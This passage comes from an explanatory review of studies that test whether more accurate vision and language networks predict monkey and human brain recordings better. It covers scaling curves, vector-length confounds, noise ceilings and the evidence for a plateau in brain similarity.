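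*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reported a reversal, in which more accurate networks tended to predict brain recordings less well. The researchers tested 135 existing networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, on electrode recordings from the IT cortex of two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 images, though at many positions.

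A follow-up, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), found that the fit to IT responses on Brain-Score peaked in networks with about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and declined in more accurate ones. At the peak, the best networks explained roughly half the variance. A similar reversal appeared when hundreds of networks from a public library were tested on the second set of recordings. EVA-02, a 2023 network that labels ImageNet pictures more accurately than people do, fitted the IT cortex no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

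The trend lines in the follow-up need some caution because they track only the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy. If a network is included only when no other network beats it on both accuracy and fit, any more accurate network included must fit worse. The line would then slope downward beyond the peak because of how the networks were selected. Linsley and colleagues also report that the correlation between accuracy and fit changes sign, which is better evidence of a decline.

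Both studies compared existing networks that differed in competence, but also in age, design and training data. Among the less accurate networks in the follow-up, those trained on more data fitted the IT cortex better. Among the more accurate ones, neither size, depth, training data nor architecture type explained the differences in fit. The results suggest that gains in accuracy no longer bring networks closer to the IT cortex, but they do not suggest that size itself makes networks less brain-like.

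### Training networks to separate size from data

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided many of these confounds by training more than 600 networks themselves. They used several architectures and sizes, and varied the amount of training data from one image per category to the full ImageNet and EcoSet collections, each with more than a million images. They compared the networks with recordings from monkeys' visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT, and with primates' behavior, measured by which objects the primates confuse.

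They fitted one curve to the brain scores and another to the behavior scores:

$$S_{\text{brain}}=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16}\qquad S_{\text{behavior}}=1-1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

*C* is the computation used in training, in units of 10 trillion operations. The brain score levels off at 0.48, and halving the remaining distance to that limit takes about 76 times more computation. The behavior score has no limit below 1, but halving its distance from 1 takes roughly 100,000 times more computation. The prediction that scale will produce perfect agreement with behavior therefore extrapolates very far.

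More data improved the scores more than larger networks did. For a computing budget *C*, the estimated best split is to increase the number of training images roughly as *C* to the power 0.7 and the number of parameters as *C* to the power 0.3. Convolutional networks started out more brain-like than transformers, but with enough training the architectures reached similar levels. The plateau also appeared in networks that learned without labels.

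Raugel and colleagues did find a rise with size, in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained DINOv3 models of four sizes on the same 1.7 billion images and used them to predict fMRI responses to photographs in eight people:

| Parameters | Average correlation with fMRI |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
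| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The differences are statistically significant but small. Each model is about four times the size of the one before, and the gain shrinks from 0.005 to 0.002, so the results fit a curve that levels off near 0.11 about as well as one that keeps rising slowly. The averages are low partly because they include many voxels that respond little to images. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation reached 0.45 in the best voxel but averaged about 0.09. That average comes from a separate analysis and may not be comparable with those in the table.

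A better reply to the claim of a plateau is that similarity could level off in the visual cortex while still rising elsewhere. In larger DINOv3 models, similarity rose mainly in higher regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, and hardly at all in early visual areas. Scores for those higher regions also took longest to reach half their final value during training. Gokce and Schrimpf likewise found larger gains in IT than in V1, but their recordings covered only visual areas.

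Data also mattered in the DINOv3 experiments. The researchers also trained three models of equal size on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite pictures and one on microscope images of cells. Training made all three more brain-like, especially the one trained on photographs. Even satellite and cell images seem to teach a network some features that brains share, perhaps because edges and textures occur in all three kinds of image.

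### Language models and brain scans

Early results for language models mostly supported the hypothesis. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) used RSA to compare 23 language models with fMRI recordings and reported that similarity rose with model size, the amount of training data and scores on benchmarks such as MMLU.

The most direct test of the hypothesis against this literature is *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review by López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues of 25 fMRI studies published since 2023. They asked whether similarity to brains increases with scale and performance, a broader range of training tasks, and training on several kinds of data. They concluded that the evidence generally supports all three, most reliably the last. In one of the studies they cite, Antonello and colleagues found that brain prediction improved with the logarithm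 of model size, so each doubling in size brought a similar gain.

The review treats size and competence as a single factor, so it cannot show which of them matters. It also summarizes the studies qualitatively, without pooling their results or weighting them by quality. Some of the studies it counts as broadly supportive suggest an early plateau. Hosseini and colleagues, for example, found that similarity was nearly maximal after 100 million words of training, and that further improvement in text prediction did not increase it. The evidence on training tasks is also mixed. One study found that instruction tuning improved the fit by 6% on average, but another found no significant benefit after controlling for size.

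Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models*, argue that much of the apparent rise comes from longer vectors. They first used 25 language models with up to 66 billion parameters to predict three sets of reading times and two sets of fMRI recordings. The fit rose significantly with model size on three of the five datasets, including one fMRI set. They then compared trained Pythia models with untrained ones of the same design, and found that the untrained models' fit also rose with size on most datasets.

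A longer vector gives the regression more numbers to combine, and even a random network passes on some information about word order and position. As the models grew, the advantage of trained models over untrained ones shrank, and on most datasets it disappeared at a few billion parameters. Vector length has a similar effect on CKA, but in the regression the extra numbers can carry information about the text.

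Comparing trained and untrained models is an important control, but it may understate the effect of training. If both fits are approaching the same noise ceiling, the difference between them has to shrink even if the trained models' representations are still improving. The shrinking advantage therefore shows more convincingly that raw scores are poor evidence of convergence than that larger models are less brain-like.

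Following a single model through training avoids the problem of vector length. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a study of 34 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training. Similarity to the brain's language areas peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, then leveled off or declined. This similarity tracked the models' command of grammar and other rules of language more closely than their ability to use language for tasks such as reasoning.

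A plateau also appears in more recent models. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) used models from three families to predict fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 3 and 14 billion parameters did equally well, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.073 lower. The other two families showed the same general pattern.

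But the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model already reached about 92% of the ceiling estimated from other people's brains, so larger models had little room to improve. The researchers also gave every model at most the 20 preceding words of the story, so the test could hardly detect whether larger models are better at following a long story.

In this study, linguistic competence and similarity to the brain also did not always go together. Models with around a billion parameters did well on tests of linguistic knowledge but predicted brain activity less well than the 3-billion-parameter models. Storing the larger models' weights at lower precision often hurt their linguistic knowledge but had little effect on how well they predicted brain activity.

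### The neighbor score on brain recordings

Most of these studies use regression or RSA, so their results are hard to compare with Huh and colleagues' main plot. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the neighbor score to fMRI recordings from six people watching *The Big Bang Theory*. It compares each short video segment's neighbors in the brain recordings with its neighbors in vision and language models of various sizes.

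Consecutive moments of a television episode tend to produce similar model representations and similar fMRI signals, because the fMRI signal changes slowly. A model and a brain can therefore show the same similarity between neighboring moments without representing anything in the scene the same way. Shuffling the moments to estimate the chance level would destroy this smoothness and make the estimate too low. Waehner and colleagues instead shifted one sequence in time relative to the other, moving the end round to the beginning, which keeps each sequence smooth but breaks the match between them.

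Similarity to the fMRI recordings was well above this chance level. The raw score changed with model size, but within each model family the chance level changed almost identically. This suggests that the models and brains shared something about the content of the episodes, but that larger models did not share more of it. The experiment used one series and few people, so it is stronger evidence that raw scores can't be trusted than that size has no effect.

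Their main experiment used models trained on EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. Among 14 such models from five families, those whose vectors better predicted standard features of the EEG signal were also more similar to models from other families. Parameter count did not consistently predict this similarity. This is some evidence that more competent models of brain recordings converge with each other, but not that ordinary AI models converge with brains.

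### Noise, training or a real difference

Noisy recordings are the explanation of a plateau that is least damaging to the hypothesis. Noise in the test recordings multiplies every model's expected correlation by the same factor, √*r*, so it makes a rising trend shallower but doesn't stop it. Noise should cause a plateau only when models are close to the ceiling, the highest score possible with those recordings. Oota and colleagues' language models may well be that close. Noise is a poor explanation for Gokce and Schrimpf's results, because their brain scores level off at 0.48 even after division by the ceiling.

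Limited recordings can also make the regression less accurate for larger networks. A larger network usually has more weights for the regression to estimate, and with few or noisy recordings the estimates may get worse even as the representation improves. *OmniMouse* (2026) found a related limit in models trained directly on activity in the mouse visual cortex, where increasing model size soon stopped helping but adding recordings continued to help. Testing the same networks with more images and more repetitions of each image would show how much of the plateau comes from limited data.

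The training objective probably explains part of the decline in the IT cortex. In a 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to recognize objects using the parts of an image that people consider important. These networks predicted IT responses significantly better than the best of the other networks tested on the same recordings. The recordings therefore hadn't limited the other networks' scores, and high accuracy doesn't have to reduce similarity to the brain. Not every other objective solves the problem, though, since the networks that Gokce and Schrimpf trained without labels also leveled off.

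There is also evidence of a real difference in how networks and people see. Without using brain recordings, Linsley and colleagues compared the image regions that networks rely on with those that people mark as important. Agreement rose with accuracy at first and then fell, as the most accurate networks made more use of backgrounds, textures and watermarks. This is compatible with the steady rise in behavioral similarity that Gokce and Schrimpf found, because a network can confuse the same objects as a primate while relying on different parts of the picture.

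Höfling and colleagues found differences between models and brains that ordinary alignment scores don't show. Each visual area in one person's brain has a characteristic pattern of similarity to the areas in another person's brain, and this pattern is stable across people. No model reproduced these patterns as well as another human brain did. The V-JEPA 2 video models had the highest overall scores but matched the patterns poorly for most areas.

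They suggest that the early rise reflects general-purpose features that any system learns from natural images, and that networks and brains then solve harder tasks in different ways. This would explain the rise and the plateau, and it resembles the coarse agreement between vision and language models. It doesn't explain the gains that Raugel and colleagues measured in higher brain regions, but they studied only one model family.

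If better models really do diverge from brains, that would count against the idea that any capable system, biological or artificial, arrives at the same representation of the world. AI models could still be becoming more like one another, because they could all converge on a representation that no brain uses. Defenders of the broader idea would have to argue that brains fall short of the shared representation, perhaps because evolution shaped them for survival with limited energy and experience. But then similarity to brains would no longer be evidence that better models are approaching that representation.
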